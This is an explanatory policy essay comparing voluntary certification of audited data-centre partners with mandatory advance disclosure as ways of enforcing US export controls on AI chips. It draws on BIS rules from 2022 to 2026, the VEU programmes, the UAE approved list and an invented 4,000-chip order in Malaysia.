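# Voluntary certification of audited partners and mandatory advance disclosure in the AI chip and cloud supply chain

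## The AI chip supply chain, its risks and the two approaches

Advanced AI chips are processors that do the vast amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. American companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The United States restricts their sale abroad, mainly to keep the most powerful chips away from China. It does this through export controls, which require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods or technology to certain places or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces these controls.

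Export controls work only if somebody knows where a chip ends up and who uses it. Governments can try to find out by certifying companies that volunteer for audits and giving them easier access in return. They can also require everyone in the trade to report shipments and customers in advance. People who work on export controls disagree about which approach is better and whether both together would be enough, largely because nobody sees the whole supply chain.

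### Who knows what along the chain

A chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD knows exactly how powerful its chips are. It also knows its direct customers and can learn something about buyers further down the supply chain. In May 2025, US investigators looking into Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the firm, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month. Nvidia also asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and caps Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

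Chip designers usually hire a foundry, typically TSMC in Taiwan, to make their chips. The foundry sees the circuit pattern and the name of the company that ordered the chip, but it cannot easily tell whether that company is a front for someone else. BIS therefore told foundries, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), to vet new chip designers and to report on their newer customers. After the foundry makes the wafers, a packager cuts them up, joins each processor to its memory and tests the result. Packagers handle the finished part, so they can check whether it matches what the designer claimed.

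A server maker such as Super Micro mounts the chips, commonly eight to a machine, in a server with a serial number. It knows who paid and where the first delivery went. But when a sale passes through a distributor, as many do, the server maker's records may end with delivery to the distributor's warehouse, while the distributor holds the only invoice that names the next buyer. After that, a server can change hands without the chip designer knowing.

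A data-centre operator should know which machines are in its building. Some operators own the servers and rent out time on them, while colocation operators rent out floor space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, said that colocation operators may see little of the ultimate users and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators anyway, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Only the cloud customer, at the end of the chain, knows for certain what it runs on the chips and on whose behalf.

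Governments often know less than any of these companies. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and has not required data centres to name their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A few weeks earlier, Singapore's authorities had complained that their American counterparts gave them little help in a 2025 investigation that included Megaspeed.

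### Diversion, misuse and security risk

Three different things can go wrong, and a measure that catches one may do nothing about the others.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip or server to a user or country for which it was not authorised. Megaspeed has been in the news over suspected diversion, which is so far unproven. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign parties that need a US licence to receive American goods and will probably not get one. US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it complies with US export controls.

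Misuse is harmful or prohibited use of computing power by a customer, including one who rents it and never holds the chips. For example, a company could rent chips in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and use them to train a model for the military of an embargoed country. A customs inspection would find every server where the paperwork says it is. Chinese firms that could not import advanced chips after 2022 reportedly leased computing power in South-east Asia instead, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Renting by itself need not be misuse, and companies long treated much of it as lawful. BIS now maintains that some of these arrangements already needed a licence, but the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), counts this among the rule's "contestable assertions".

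Security risk is the risk that someone steals chips, data or AI model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from a data centre, or tampers with them there or on the way there. For example, a technician could plug a drive into a server and copy the weights a tenant has stored on it. This can happen even if the operator and its customers are honest.

### An invented order for 4,000 chips

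Suppose a data-centre operator in Malaysia, with no American parent company, orders 500 servers from an American server maker. Each server holds eight chips in the class of Nvidia's H100, for a total of 4,000. The operator plans to rent them out.

US rules measure such an order by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 16,000. Multiplying by the length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, so the invented order of 4,000 chips has a TPP of 4,000 × 16,000, or 64 million.

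If the rules limited only each chip's TPP, a buyer could get around them by purchasing a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added a second test, performance density, in October 2023, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes.

The countries that matter most for the rules are in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries as of November 2026, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For export-control purposes China includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules add Macau. The list changes slightly over time. The version in Mondaq's 2023 account included Cyprus but not Nicaragua. The chip rules often depend on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company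 is treated as Chinese wherever its servers are.

BIS combined these tests in a threshold it introduced in November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence for any data centre anywhere in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Malaysian operator would therefore exceed the limit by renting a little under a fifth of its order to Chinese companies.

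In US government documents since 29 September 2026, including the recent rules, "Super Intelligence", or "SI", means AI, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order that day replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition, which covers whatever existing US law calls artificial intelligence.

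### Audited partners and advance disclosure

In an audited-partner programme, companies voluntarily accept security conditions and inspection in return for easier treatment, such as shipments without individual licences. The American model was the data-centre validated end user (VEU) programme, under which BIS approved foreign data centres in advance after reviewing their customers and security. BIS created the programme in October 2024 and removed it in November 2026.

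Advance disclosure is a legal duty on everyone in a class to give an authority specified information before a shipment, sale or service, with no reward for complying. Malaysia has had something like it since 14 July 2025. Anyone who knows or suspects that American AI chips are headed for misuse or a restricted activity must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025). This is a narrow form of disclosure, since honest traders with no suspicions have nothing to report and smugglers don't want to report themselves. The same rule requires a permit for every export and transhipment of such chips, so it is also partly a licensing rule. The Malaysian government is considering a broader duty that would require companies planning to build data centres to disclose the operator,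 the location and the number of chips they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

Applied to the invented order, the two approaches ask for different work from different people.

| | Audited-partner programme | Advance disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator (buyer) | Applies before ordering; opens its site, security and customer records to inspectors, and keeps them open | Declares who owns it, where the 500 servers will stand and, if the duty covers services, who will rent them |
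| American server maker (seller) | Confirms that the operator is on the approved list, ships without a licence and keeps records | Files the buyer, any distributor, the delivery address and the chip count before the servers leave |
| Authority | Judges the company, then re-inspects it | Reads the filing and decides in time whether to step in |

An ordinary export licence combines elements of both approaches. The exporter applies for a particular transaction, and BIS considers the parties and the chance that the chips will go to China or serve a military. The application gives BIS much the same facts as an advance notice would, at about the same time. But if the authority does nothing, a seller under a disclosure duty may ship once it has filed and any waiting period has ended, while a seller who needs a licence has to keep waiting. Licences can also require parts of an audit. In January 2026,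 BIS agreed to consider licences for certain chips to China, with conditions that included customer checks and third-party testing (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

At least one American procedure falls in between, because it starts with a notice but, somewhat like a licence, has the exporter wait for an answer. Under the "notified advanced computing" exception, as it stood in April 2024, an exporter of certain less powerful chips to D:5 countries gave BIS notice and waited 25 days, after which BIS confirmed that the exporter could rely on the exception. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) sets out the steps.

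Self-certification involves no inspection. The Malaysian operator would sign a statement that it will not resell the servers or rent them to forbidden customers, and the server maker would keep it on file. Promises to a supplier, such as the 49% cap that Nvidia sets for its cloud partners, also count as self-certification unless someone outside the two companies checks them.

A report filed after a sale can help an investigator trace a missing server, but it comes too late to stop the shipment. If the buyer of the 500 servers had an American parent, the seller would need no licence under the November 2026 rule but would have to report the sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month, as Katten explains. Servers that left on 2 December would appear in a report at the start of January.

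### How free the choice to join is

An audited-partner programme is voluntary in that no law compels a company to apply, but how free a company is to decline depends on what happens to those that stay out. Until 19 November 2026 the Malaysian operator needed no US licence for its 4,000 chips, so certification could have offered it little. Since that date its supplier has needed one, and BIS decides case by case. The operator would now have good reason to accept a lot of inspection in return for a certificate that lifted this requirement. If BIS delayed applications or refused most of them, an operator that depended on American chips would have to join or change its business.

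Something similar already exists at the other end of the chain. Foundries and packagers anywhere in the world need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". A designer becomes approved by applying to BIS and satisfying its End-user Review Committee. The authorized category is open only to designers from certain countries, and Israel is not one of them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers outside those countries face immediate disruption unless they already hold approved status. Applying is voluntary, but an Israeli designer of these chips has little practical choice, because without approval its foundries and packagers need a licence to hand them over.

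If companies lose little by staying out of a certification programme, its members will mostly be companies that were already careful, and a low rate of violations among them may have nothing to do with the audits. Members' behaviour is better evidence of what inspection does when staying out is ruinous, because reluctant companies then join as well.

### US rules in December 2026

BIS first restricted advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to more chips, more countries and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. For the next eighteen months the rule remained formally in place but had no effect, and companies in Malaysia and Singapore kept buying chips without licences.

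On 19 November 2026 BIS replaced it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with the exemption for American-owned recipients, and adds the 12-million-TPP control on remote access. Sales to D:5 countries generally still face a presumption of denial, except for some less powerful chips for China. Countries in Groups D:1 and D:4 that are not in D:5 have a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Certification remains for chip designers and for a set of pre-approved entities in the United Arab Emirates.

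The Malaysian operator therefore has no American data-centre certificate to apply for in December 2026, and its supplier cannot file a notice in place of a licence application. BIS will judge that application partly by how effective Malaysia's export controls are and how well Malaysia cooperates. Morrison Foerster calculates that comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

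## The case for certifying audited partners

BIS set out the case for certification in September 2024, when it opened its existing programme for trusted foreign companies to data centres. *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) explained that a data centre would meet strict requirements "up front", and American exporters could then ship to it under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences. Alan Estevez, who then ran the agency, said the programme would "rigorously vet applicants". Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, said data centres committed to "the highest security standards" would get easier access to American technology. She had said that April that BIS wanted to let more exporters sell to credible foreign customers without first applying for a licence, according to Export Compliance Daily's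 *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*.

### What the argument assumes

The main argument for certification is that it lets officials examine a buyer more thoroughly. If an operator buys 500 servers in five orders over two years, officials may get five licence applications, each showing the same buyer, the same address and the number of chips ordered. If they examine the operator once instead, they have time to read its security plan, ask who its customers are and visit the building. They can spend the time they save on buyers they know nothing about.

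Supporters also assume that companies will follow the rules to keep their certification. A certified data centre operator that gets new chips without waiting for a licence has an advantage over its competitors, particularly when customers want the latest generation. If officials caught it renting to a forbidden customer, it would lose that advantage on every future order, which could cost it far more than it earned from the customer.

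Finally, a company that joins a certification programme agrees to let inspectors into its data centre and to open its records. Inspectors can then check whether the operator locks its server room or lets former employees keep their passwords, which a shipping document cannot show. An authority can learn from advance disclosure where chips are going, but certification also deals directly with security risk.

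### How a data centre qualified

The BIS rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024), took effect on 2 October 2024. It was useful only where American chips already needed a licence, as they did in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which was then in Country Group D:4. So suppose the operator with the order for 500 servers had its building in Abu Dhabi.

The operator, or a supplier acting for it, had to send BIS a list of the items it wanted and a long description of itself. The operator had to name its current and potential customers, unless a law forbade this or the circumstances were exceptional, and disclose any dealings with organisations on the main American blacklists. For each building, it had to describe the physical security and the "logical" security, meaning controls on who can log in to the machines and what they can do. BIS also wanted plans for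 cybersecurity, staff vetting and reporting incidents, a description of the network, and an explanation of how the operator would keep prohibited vendors out of its supply chain.

The operator also had to explain how much computing power its end uses required, which let reviewers check the size of the order. If the customers it named could use only 1,000 of the 4,000 chips, it would have to explain what the other 3,000 were for.

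The End-User Review Committee, chaired by the Department of Commerce with members from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, decided on the application. It considered the operator's record on export controls, technology plans and relationships with American and foreign companies, and could ask for a site visit before approving the application.

Approval also depended on the operator's country. The UAE government would have had to approach the Commerce and State Departments and assure them that the operator would use the chips safely and securely. The committee would also weigh the country's own export controls. An honest and well-run operator could therefore fail to get approval because its government was slow or unwilling.

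If the committee agreed, BIS would send the operator a letter listing what the operator could receive and on what conditions. BIS's examples of conditions included denying access to anyone working for a company on the Entity List, admitting American inspectors, and not providing computing power above certain thresholds to entities or countries of concern. The last condition limits renting, and BIS could have used it against misuse two years before it introduced the 12-million-TPP threshold, although only at data centres that joined.

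Suppliers could then ship without individual licences once the operator had certified in writing what it would do with the chips. They also had to tell the operator in writing what they shipped. The operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own authorised sites, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad.

Every six months the operator had to report to BIS which chips it held, when they had arrived and who had received them. It also had to describe how it was using the computing power, and list its customers and what each one did. BIS could inspect the records on site. With these reports, an investigator could compare the suppliers' shipping notices with the operator's inventory, and the inventory with the machines in the building. If fifty servers were missing, one of these comparisons would show a discrepancy, unless the operator lied in its reports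 and nobody counted the machines.

The operator had to tell BIS promptly about any material change. BIS's regulation, *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, allowed the government to revise, suspend or revoke the status, entirely or in part. A refusal was much less serious, because it created no new licence requirement and the operator could still receive chips under ordinary licences.

The rule assigned inspections to US officials and gave independent auditors no fixed role. BIS mentioned third-party monitoring only as an example of the security measures that an operator might describe.

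### How many data centres joined

BIS estimated that the rule would bring ten applications, but it does not appear to have published a count of approvals. It had promised to list every approved data centre in the regulations by name and location, so the lack of any known example suggests, but does not prove, that it approved few or none.

The programme had little time to attract members. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the status into several types, including one that let companies from the United States and certain allies build data centres abroad under a single authorisation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration shelved the rule four months later. BIS's instructions for applicants, the *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, were still in the regulations in late August 2026.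 Holland & Knight reports that BIS removed the authorisation on 19 November.

Katten describes the data-centre programme as part of the Diffusion Rule, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created it three months before that rule. In the summary of the November rule, BIS explained that the Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced" and gave no separate reason for ending the certification of data centres. The removal is therefore poor evidence that certification failed, and the programme probably never had enough members to succeed or fail.

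### The older programme in China

The general VEU programme, from which BIS developed the data-centre version, dates from June 2007. It let suppliers send listed equipment and technology to member companies in China, and later in India, without individual licences. Members could use what they received only for civil purposes. Those in China included subsidiaries of AMD, Applied Materials and Boeing.

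The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in 2008 and warned that Commerce might not be able to ensure that approved companies in China used American chip-making equipment as intended. This was mainly because the US had no agreement with China that specifically covered inspections of these companies. A company that agrees to inspections cannot guarantee them if its government can keep American officials out of the country.

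The data-centre programme dealt with much of this problem. BIS excluded D:5 countries, including China, and asked for the host government's assurances before approval. These conditions probably made inspections more feasible, but the programme left out the countries where the United States worries most about misuse.

BIS later revoked the validated end-user status of several companies in China. It removed three in December 2024, in a rule that also added 140 names to the Entity List (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). In September 2025 it announced that it was removing Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese operations and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), a plant that Intel had sold to SK hynix. The change took effect on 31 December (BIS, 2025, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's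 Republic of China*).

The Commerce Department presented this second removal as closing a loophole that put American manufacturers at a disadvantage. It did not accuse the Korean-owned plants of diverting equipment. This case is awkward for the argument that status rewards good conduct. Samsung and SK hynix had planned and run their factories around the status, and lost it because American policy changed. Other companies might reasonably conclude that good behaviour won't protect their status and that they should spend less on earning it.

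A supporter can answer that factories in China were always a special case, because the rivalry between the two countries made any favour to them precarious. An operator in a friendly country would face less of this risk, but still some. The data-centre status formally lasted barely two years, and a company that had built its security plans around it would have lost it in November 2026 regardless of its conduct.

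### The approved recipients in the UAE

BIS has kept a form of certification for the UAE. On 10 July 2026 it moved the country into a more favourable export group (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted recipients on an approved list. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list (Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*), so an approved company cannot simply pass its servers to an unapproved one.

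The list has three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Two AI companies based in the UAE. If they do not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to BIS to keep their approval.
- Certain AI companies with headquarters in the United States, and their subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, count eight.

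The promises that BIS and the lawyers mention came mostly from the UAE government. BIS justified the new status partly by the country's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology", in a press release quoted in Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*. The UAE also reaffirmed that it would match the investment in its own AI infrastructure with investment in the United States, according to the Crowell & Moring article. The investment promise has nothing to do with where chips end up or how well a data centre guards them.

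In its explanation of the rule, BIS does not mention an independent audit or the customer lists, security plans and six-monthly reports of the 2024 programme. It may still have attached terms to particular companies, since each has its own entry on the list. BIS reviews new commercial applicants case by case, considering American security and foreign policy interests. For the wider exception covering military and other sensitive goods, it says this review includes the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record".

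| | General VEU, from 2007 | Data-centre VEU, October 2024 to November 2026 | UAE approved list, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | China and India | Countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except D:5 | UAE |
| Who decides | End-User Review Committee | End-User Review Committee | BIS |
| Host government's part | Committee considers its export controls | Gives assurances on safe and secure use | Promises to prevent diversion and to invest in the United States |
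| Visits by US officials | Company agrees to them | Company agrees to them | Not in BIS's explanation |
| Regular reports | Re-exporters, yearly | Re-exporters and data centres, every six months | Not in BIS's explanation |

The requirement that the two Emirati companies become American concerns their legal identity rather than their conduct. BIS does not explain in the preamble what becoming a US company would involve. American ownership might make a company easier to investigate and punish, but it would not by itself show that the servers were secure or that the customers were who they claimed to be.

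Approval for the list does not cancel the separate licence requirements that depend on how the chips are used. BIS included its November 2026 control on remote access among those requirements, according to Morrison Foerster. A supplier would therefore still need a licence if it knew that an approved Emirati data centre would rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

In 2024, Estevez and Kendler argued for strict vetting and continuing inspection. The success or failure of the UAE arrangement will provide little evidence about how a programme with real audits would perform.

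### Objections and replies

After officials approve a company, it may get a new owner, take on different customers or lose the manager who ran its security. A wrong certificate lets through every order until somebody notices, not just one order, as a wrong decision on an individual licence would. To address this, the 2024 programme required operators to report every six months and disclose changes. However, operators wrote those reports themselves, and a dishonest operator would leave a forbidden customer off the list.

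Supporters can fairly reply that licence applications also depend largely on what the parties tell the government, and contain less that an official could check. How certification compares with licensing therefore depends on how often inspectors return. BIS promised to review records periodically and to inspect "as necessary", but set no interval for either. Annual visits to each data centre would have kept the vetting thorough, but if officials had visited once and then relied on records sent to them, it would gradually have become self-certification.

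Another objection is that BIS could examine buyers just as thoroughly through licensing. It can refuse to license an order until the buyer supplies a security plan and a customer list, and it can make inspections a condition of the licence. But if BIS did this for every order, the buyer and officials would have to repeat the work each time. A single licence covering several years of orders to one site would avoid the repetition, but it would in effect be a certificate. I think it is more useful to debate what the authority examines and how often than what the permission is called.

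Certification lets officials concentrate on uncertified buyers, who include the people most likely to divert chips, since they won't apply. It doesn't stop a smuggler from setting up a new company, giving a plausible address and buying from a distributor where unlisted buyers need no licence. How much time it frees for officials depends on the number of licence applications it replaces. BIS expected the whole UAE rule, which covers many goods besides chips, to reduce applications by about 50 a year. That alone would not greatly reduce an agency's workload, although a few of those applications could be for very large orders. In November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to five more countries, so certification could now save more time.

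A government might also be unwilling to revoke a valuable certification. The more chips an operator has bought, the more customers and investors revocation would hurt. In the UAE, the companies' access to chips is part of a wider relationship that includes military cooperation and promised investment, and Washington might hesitate to damage that relationship over a suspicious customer list. Revoking a certificate stops new shipments but does not bring back chips that have already arrived.

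Operators keep needing new chips, because a data centre with last year's processors loses business to one with this year's. The threat to cut off supplies therefore stays strong for as long as American chips are ahead. Officials can also suspend part of an authorisation, which is easier than ending it. The threat is much weaker against an operator that plans to make its money quickly and close.

The hardest objection to answer is that inspectors can count servers, test the locks and read the access logs, but will find it harder to tell whether a tenant is training a model for a forbidden customer, because the machines look the same whatever they are computing. The operator may not know either. The 2024 programme required a description of each customer's use, but an operator who cannot see the work has to rely on what the tenant tells it.

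Supporters can argue that an imperfect view inside a data centre is better than none. This argument was strong until recently, because no general rule required operators to disclose their customers. Since November 2026, however, as Katten points out, a supplier must presume that a data centre has a prohibited use if its operator refuses to provide information about its customers. Operators anywhere in the world that want American chips now have a reason to answer questions about their tenants even if they don't volunteer for certification. Suppliers still have no right to enter the data centre to check the answers.

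## The case for mandatory advance disclosure

Supporters of advance disclosure want the law to require reports from everyone in the trade, because the people most likely to divert chips won't apply for certification.

American officials have argued for mandatory advance disclosure at least twice. In October 2023 BIS asked the White House budget office for emergency approval to collect notices before certain chips went to China. Eileen Albanese (2023), who ran the BIS office for national security controls, wrote in *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088* that the notices would allow "additional oversight" without burdening exporters unnecessarily.

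In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed regular reports on very large computing clusters. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said this would help the government "keep pace with new developments in AI technology" (quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*). BIS said in a press release that the information was vital to ensuring that AI had "limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors".

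### Why everyone would have to report

The case for mandatory disclosure depends partly on who files. An operator in Johor that plans to send its servers on to China will keep quiet, but the American server maker that sells to it can still report the order, and an honest seller has little reason to hide the buyer's name.

Requiring every seller to disclose its orders in advance would also let an authority add them up, which no single seller can do. Suppose five distributors each sell 100 servers to a company whose building has enough power for 200. Each sale would look ordinary on its own. An authority with all five reports would know that the company had ordered 500 servers, and could ask where it planned to put them. If only two of the distributors belonged to a voluntary scheme, the authority would know about only 200 servers, which the building could power.

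Advance disclosure also lets officials ask questions about an order while the seller still has the servers. Once the servers are in China, officials can blacklist or prosecute whoever sent them, but they probably won't get the servers back.

Finally, a false report is an offence in itself. American export regulations forbid false statements to BIS, and a general federal statute makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency about something material. Suppose a distributor reports that 500 servers will go to a building in Johor, where an inspector finds only an empty shed. To prove diversion, prosecutors would have to trace the servers to a forbidden user, perhaps with evidence from a country that refuses to help. To prove a false statement, they would need the report and evidence that the distributor knew about the shed, such as an email. This is easier but can still be hard, because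 a distributor that honestly repeated its customer's lie has not committed the crime.

### The notified advanced computing exception

BIS put a version of this idea into practice in October 2023. Its tighter limits on advanced chips also covered some less powerful data-centre chips and some consumer chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) created a licence exception, "notified advanced computing" (NAC), for these products. The advance notices under this exception were meant to let BIS and other agencies evaluate the national security risk of each sale.

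Suppose an American supplier wants to sell 1,000 data-centre chips to a company in Shanghai, each with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 750 square millimetres. BIS divides TPP by area to get performance density, which here is 4. The chip qualifies for the exception, which covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92. An H100 is far too powerful to qualify. The exception also covers some chips with a lower TPP but a high density.

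The supplier would then go through these steps, which BIS sets out in *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*:

1. It gets a written purchase order from the buyer. It can send commercial samples without one.
2. At least 25 calendar days before shipping, it files a notice through BIS's online licensing system, on much the same form as a licence application. It gives the chip's TPP and performance density and attaches a data sheet, or something similar, to show how the chip was designed and marketed.
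3. BIS reviews the notice, together with the other export control agencies.
4. If BIS decides that the sale needs a licence, it tells the supplier within 25 days of registering the notice. If the supplier hears nothing, it checks BIS's tracking system on the 25th day and finds either a confirmation number or a refusal.
5. With a confirmation number, the supplier enters it in the customs export filing and ships. After a refusal, it must apply for a licence or drop the sale.

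The supplier also has to name the other parties to the sale and give the sale's volume and value, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024). Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that each notice could cover up to six items when BIS opened the system for filing.

A supplier may have to wait longer than 25 days. The 25-day period pauses if BIS's funding lapses, if a catastrophe such as extreme weather interrupts government services, or if the processing system fails for several days. A supplier that files just before a government shutdown has to wait until the shutdown ends.

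In April 2024, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) extended the duty to sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, so a sale to the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore would now need a notice too. It also explained that one notice can cover several shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to the stated quantity and value. These figures can be estimates of future sales, which saves paperwork but also lets a supplier with a high estimate clear many months of sales at once.

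The procedure has a bigger gap after delivery. The notice identifies only the first recipient, and nobody has to notify BIS if the Shanghai company later sells the chips to another company in China. Separate rules still forbid some transfers, for example to military users, but BIS would have to find out about those transfers some other way.

The exception probably still exists. It was in the regulations in March 2026, according to *License Exceptions*, a copy of the rules on the customs website CustomsMobile. Holland & Knight names two other licence exceptions that BIS removed in November 2026, both from the AI Diffusion Rule.

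BIS has demanded more from sellers of stronger chips. Its January 2026 licensing policy (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants to certify, with supporting data, that the United States has enough of the chips that exporting them won't delay American orders. The supplier of grey-zone chips only has to describe its product and its sale.

### The 2024 proposal on computing clusters

The September 2024 proposal covered computing power that companies in the United States were building or planning. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a company would have had to report if it trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or if it had a cluster that could do at least 10²⁰ operations a second and whose machines exchanged data at 300 gigabits a second or faster. The network condition matters because the chips that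 train a large model together must constantly exchange results, so the same number of machines is much less useful for this without fast links.

A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach the cluster threshold. At full speed, a cluster that size could do 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. The hypothetical Malaysian order of 4,000 chips would reach only about 4% of the threshold. The threshold is about 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times the 12-million limit in the remote-access rule.

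The duty would have worked roughly as follows:

- Covered US companies would report every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. A developer that intended in January to switch on a large cluster in May would have to tell BIS well before it did so.
- Companies with nothing to report would have to confirm this every quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a summary in a database of AI laws and policies.
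- Companies would have to answer BIS's follow-up questions, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains.

Requiring companies to sign a confirmation when they have nothing to report is a clever part of the design, because a company hiding a large cluster would have to lie in writing. If only companies with large clusters had to write to BIS, officials could not tell whether a silent company had no such cluster or had ignored the rule.

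A company could still have stayed under the threshold by building two unconnected clusters of 60,000 H100s. The proposal also would have done little about chips going abroad, since it applied to US companies and to clusters far larger than a smuggler is likely to assemble. It was better suited to helping the government learn who has a lot of computing power than to stopping diversion.

BIS based the proposal mainly on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI and on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. The proposal was not yet final in November 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS appears never to have issued a final rule, so nobody knows how many companies would have reported late or what BIS would have done with the reports.

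### Notices that can stop a sale

The chip exception and the cluster proposal both require companies to tell the government something in advance, but only the chip exception lets BIS stop them from going ahead. The supplier of the 1,000 chips can't ship until it has a confirmation number, while the owner of a planned cluster would have reported its plans and carried on building.

| | NAC exception | 2024 cluster proposal | Sales to US-owned buyers in five countries, from November 2026 |
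|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Exporter or re-exporter | US company with a large model or cluster | Supplier |
| When | At least 25 days before shipment | Every quarter, with plans for six months | Monthly, after the sale |
| If BIS does nothing | Supplier waits for the result on day 25 | Company goes ahead | Chips are already with the buyer |
| What BIS gets | A chance to block the sale | A picture of large computing projects | A record of where chips went |

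A veto can stop a particular sale if somebody spots the problem in time. It also delays every honest seller by 25 days, and officials must decide on each notice. A government could manage this for a fairly narrow group of products but would struggle to do it for every computer part.

A notice that only informs costs less and can cover more companies. It can show officials which distributor has suddenly tripled its sales to one address, and where to send inspectors. It can also lead to a veto if it arrives before the chips leave, because American export rules let BIS tell a company that a particular transaction needs a licence. A monthly report on past sales can at best help stop the buyer's next order.

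Advance notice can also give a dishonest buyer time to rush a purchase through. BIS raised a similar concern about its chip controls of October 2022. When companies asked for more time to prepare, it replied that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China acquire and stockpile equipment. A buyer who only has to report future plans can still bring the purchase forward, but a waiting period for each shipment prevents this because the seller can't deliver until it ends.

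BIS seems to decide whether to require a licence or a report according to how much it trusts the buyer. Its November 2026 rule, for example, replaces the licence with a report when the buyer is American-owned. This makes sense if American ownership reduces the risk of diversion. If it doesn't, BIS will learn about the problem from a report on chips that have already shipped.

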